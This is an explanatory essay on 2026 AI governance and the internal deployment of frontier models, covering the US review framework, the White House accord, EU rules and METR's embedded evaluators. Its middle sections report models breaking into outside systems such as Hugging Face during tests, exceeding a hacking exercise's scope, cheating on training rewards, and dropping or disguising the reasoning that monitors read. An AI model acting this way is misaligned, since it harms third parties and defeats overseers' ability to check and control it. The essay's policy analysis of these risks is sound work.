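The June executive order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for reviewing models before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says developers would give the government access for up to 30 days. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it private. Smaller developers therefore didn't know how it would apply to them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies with open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit their models at all, and that some feared customers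 would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

The review gives officials no formal veto. But a developer that ignores their objections knows that the Commerce Department can send an export-control letter, as it did to Anthropic. That threat may make the voluntary process compulsory in practice, without the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that a law could provide.

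On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor to assess them, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

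The companies later agreed on deadlines of 31 December for forming the internal teams and hiring auditors, and 31 January 2027 for putting minimum standards for their controls in place. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one in December and release a new model in January, before the auditor reported. Even a damning report wouldn't stop the release unless the company's own leadership or board acted on it.

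All three proposals in Congress would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require the regulator's approval before a developer released an advanced model, so a slow decision would delay the release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which could leave developers unsure what would get a model blocked.

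The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three is law, and at the recent pace of releases, several generations of models would probably come out before the SAFE AI Act took full effect.

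Amodei had asked for something like these powers two days before the June order. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Without such protection, a licensing law would make it easier to repeat an episode like June's, because the government would no longer have to stretch export law to stop a model it disliked.

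The European Union already has binding rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need approval before a release. The Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

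These powers can keep a dangerous American model out of Europe, but they can't make Anthropic offer Mythos to a European hospital and would not have kept Fable 5 running there on 12 June.

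## When the strongest models are used only inside the company

When a company decides not to sell a model, its staff can still use it to write code, design experiments, look for flaws in the company's own systems and produce training material for the next model. If the European Commission withdrew a model from sale, the developer's staff in California could also keep using it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and for 15 weeks before ordinary customers could buy Fable 5, a model of similar ability. In mid-July, Anthropic's most capable model was the unreleased Model 2, which was slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the two together.

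Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned about internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). Laws and company policies mostly covered a model's release, although the strongest models appear first inside the company and may do their most valuable work there. Stix and colleagues feared that a model doing much of a company's research could escape control without anyone noticing, and that a few people could gain great power before outsiders knew. They noted that a laboratory working with dangerous viruses needs safeguards even if it never sells anything. They wanted safety frameworks to cover internal use, companies to limit which staff and systems can use a model, and governments to receive some information about it.

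Much of their case rested on analogies, because outsiders had little data on internal use in 2025. METR began collecting some in February 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### How the gap can widen

Suppose a company always releases a model three months after its staff start using it. If the company doubles its pace of development, it makes as much progress in those three months as it used to make in six. Customers fall further behind the staff, even though they wait no longer.

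Something like this may be happening at Anthropic. Most of the METR staff who worked on an assessment in October thought the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had the previous year (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026; ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Progress on work that is harder to specify or check may have sped up less.

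The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up limit how far a company can accelerate by using its best model to build a better one. If coding used to take half of the researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% as long, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. To go further, the company would need more chips to run experiments on, or AI that chooses better experiments.

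Competition also limits the gap. Rivals have internal models too, and an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview within months. A company can therefore get further ahead of its customers without getting further ahead of its rivals.

Outsiders learn about internal models late. METR (2026) made its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them almost seven weeks later, on 9 November, when Anthropic released the model. METR thought the model was a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

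A company can also publish less precise information than it has. Brinsa compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. Using the private report, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was consistent with all this, but also with a factor of 1.3.

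### What unreleased models have done

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with an unreleased research version of Claude. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

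Mathematicians could therefore confirm the result without having the model. But a correct proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, what the work cost or whether the model could solve another equally hard problem. It also doesn't help mathematicians elsewhere who want to use the model on a different conjecture.

Outsiders can't check the second result at all. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the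 public.

Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The case for secrecy is stronger here than for most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. A programmer can often patch a faulty line of code in a day, but replacing an encryption method means changing every system that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish moving their own systems to newer standards, which rest on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027.

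The move won't protect secrets sent by the old methods. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later, so those secrets are safe only if the weaknesses stay hidden for as long as the secrets matter. It's hard to say how long the weaknesses will stay hidden. Two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, and they acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research.

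### Keeping future models inside

Some employees think the strongest models should never go on sale. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. They also said employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

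The sources gave two technical reasons for their worry. More capable models are better at earning rewards in training by cheating. The most advanced internal models also sometimes leave out the written reasoning that monitors rely on, or replace it with a "cover story".

Readers can't check how much more powerful these models are, and worried employees are more likely to talk to journalists than contented ones. But the account fits OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6 Astra had become better at controlling its written reasoning. The results in mathematics and cryptography also came from unreleased models.

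An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In this view, the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of a model. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic's answer is right about the model's own behaviour, since an internal model can still attack someone or sabotage the company's research. But keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from asking it for an exploit. This helps when the main danger is misuse by customers, as it was with Mythos Preview. The table separates this danger from three others that remain when a model is kept internal.

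| Risk | What keeping the model internal does |
|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Removes it |
| Harm by the model during tests or internal use | Does little to prevent it, and tests often run without safeguards |
| Theft of the weights | Leaves the file as a target, but prevents copying through the model's answers |
| Concentration of knowledge and power | Increases it |

### Harm during tests and internal use

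Mills says unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's test in July 2026, and Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says hundreds of agents were involved. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and withholding the models from customers did not protect it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in security tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the tests to the internet.

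An early version of Opus 4.6 caused one of these cases in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, after its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked as if they might involve internet access. It found no other cases as serious. If an agent had gotten into the town library's website in January, the library might not have heard about it until late summer.

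When the British government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, it deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute no longer runs its tests this way.

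Observers disagree about how much these incidents reveal about the models. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents came from the faulty set-up rather than from misaligned goals, a position it later walked back. The set-up matters, because a model with no connection can't reach anyone. But the British runs all had the same connection, and the model stayed within the exercise in 34 of them, so the connection alone doesn't explain why it didn't in the other nine.

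Agents that do ordinary work inside an AI company may be more dangerous than agents in a test, because they can reach the company's code, its chips and the training of later models. In its risk report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models more likely to arise from its own use of them than from customers' use. A separate commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights a case the company disclosed in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

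### Theft of the weights

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the weights of the leading models they sell, so withholding a model adds little protection for its weights, though fewer computers may hold a copy. Withholding does prevent distillation, in which outsiders train another model on its answers, because they never see those answers. A thief would gain more from stealing an unreleased model's weights than from stealing those of a model already on sale, because defenders would have nothing as good.

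The size of a large model makes it slow to steal. A model with a trillion parameters is roughly a terabyte, which a thief would need about 22 hours to copy out at 100 megabits a second. A limit of 10 megabits a second would stretch that to more than nine days, long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind on outgoing data in 2025.

Such limits don't protect what a model has discovered. A method for breaking an encryption scheme might fit in a short document, which an employee could photograph or remember. According to the December statement, the two companies restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to both their internal models and the ones on sale, so that the models don't help develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

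### Concentration of knowledge and power

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is increasingly held only by two companies and the officials they consult. The public received conflicting notices. On 2 December, three federal bodies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency, issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

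People without the details can't judge their own exposure. Bitcoin, for example, relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has approved a payment, and the companies haven't disclosed whether their findings affect it. Someone who knew the answer could trade on it. The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, could use a hidden weakness to read other people's messages. There is no public evidence that anyone has done either.

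Some of the people Mills describes think a solution is to keep the strongest models inside the leading companies and let outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics and business. Claude Security already works this way. This approach would spread many of the benefits, but the company would choose which problems its best model worked on. A drug company could buy a list of promising molecules, while a rival of the AI developer might not be able to buy anything.

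### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) examined Anthropic's August rating of "low" for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. METR's best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

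A conclusion that a model is safe because its abilities are limited can change quickly. Suppose a model can cause a catastrophe only if it is able to do so in secret, has goals that lead it to try, and gets past the company's monitoring. If we give these conditions invented chances of 5%, 10% and 20%, the risk is 0.1%. If the next model certainly has the ability and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2%. A more capable model would probably also be better at evading the monitoring, which would raise the risk further.

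METR based this review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. From examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

METR had much better access when it examined the risk of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

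Anthropic wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Removing it protects Anthropic's business, but the safety concern is also reasonable, since publishing ways to do AI research faster would speed up the race between developers. But without that information, readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR itself thought was open to several interpretations.

### Was the Mythos Preview disclosure late?

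Along with the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic published a separate discussion of alignment risk on 7 April. Critics complained that this discussion should have come sooner. The company's policy at the time required one in two situations:

- when Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report;
- within 30 days, when it determined that a model in internal use posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

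If the 30 days began when staff first used the model on 24 February, they ended on 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April. The launch partners had received the model some weeks before that date. If giving it to them was a public deployment, the discussion was late for that reason too.

Anthropic can be defended on the 30-day rule because it rated the alignment risk very low, and a very low risk may not be a "significant" one. Critics answered that the policy compares a model with the public ones, and Anthropic had found this one riskier. The release to partners may not count as "public", which normally refers to the general public, who never got access. But Anthropic referred to the rule on releases in the system card when explaining why it was publishing the discussion, which suggests that it thought a restricted release could count.

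The policy didn't clearly cover a release to a few dozen approved organisations. It also set no deadline for deciding whether an internal model was risky enough, so a company could keep the 30-day period from starting by postponing the decision. The 12-day delay probably harmed nobody, but the gap in the policy would matter more with a more dangerous model.

### Laws on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws to mention internal use directly. A large developer's published safety framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public doesn't see the summaries.

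The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks but sets no minimum for how strict those frameworks must be. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. But the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Cases where a model deceives its developer count only if they occur outside tests designed to provoke deception and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might therefore not count.

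The European Union's code of practice is stricter about such events. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. They also agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff. When they report on a model to the European AI Office, they must describe how they use it to develop or test other models.

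Signing the code is voluntary, and it's unclear how much of the AI Act behind it applies to models used only internally. Most of the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. Its preamble suggests that they don't apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim this exemption for a model that only its researchers use. Regulators could reply that a model used to train or test a commercial model is essential to that product. Matteo Pistillo, who co-wrote Apollo's paper, later examined arguments on both sides in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025).

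### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has gone beyond both sets of rules by letting outsiders work in its offices. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues (Sizov, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

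Under this agreement, Anthropic gave up its right to veto what METR publishes. It can still redact information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models, and METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better than those for METR's November assessment, when Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

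SE Gyges had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Benton announced in September that he was moving from Anthropic's safety team to METR. Such moves are hard to avoid because few people outside the companies know how to assess a frontier model, but a financial auditor with similar ties might have to withdraw from the audit.

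The objection about size is also serious. If six people each spent one minute on every record that Anthropic flagged in its search for break-ins, they would need almost 13 years of working days. They will have to use AI to read most of the evidence, and will then need to know whether that AI is reliable.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic problem that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because it learned during training how to pass. Auditors normally check a company's claims against an agreed standard, but none exists here. Cotra thinks such standards can't develop if the public has to rely on judgements without seeing the evidence for them.

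Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank can't remove them. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, along with a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own development. Until a law requires such evaluators, METR's access to Anthropic's unreleased models depends on Anthropic's consent.
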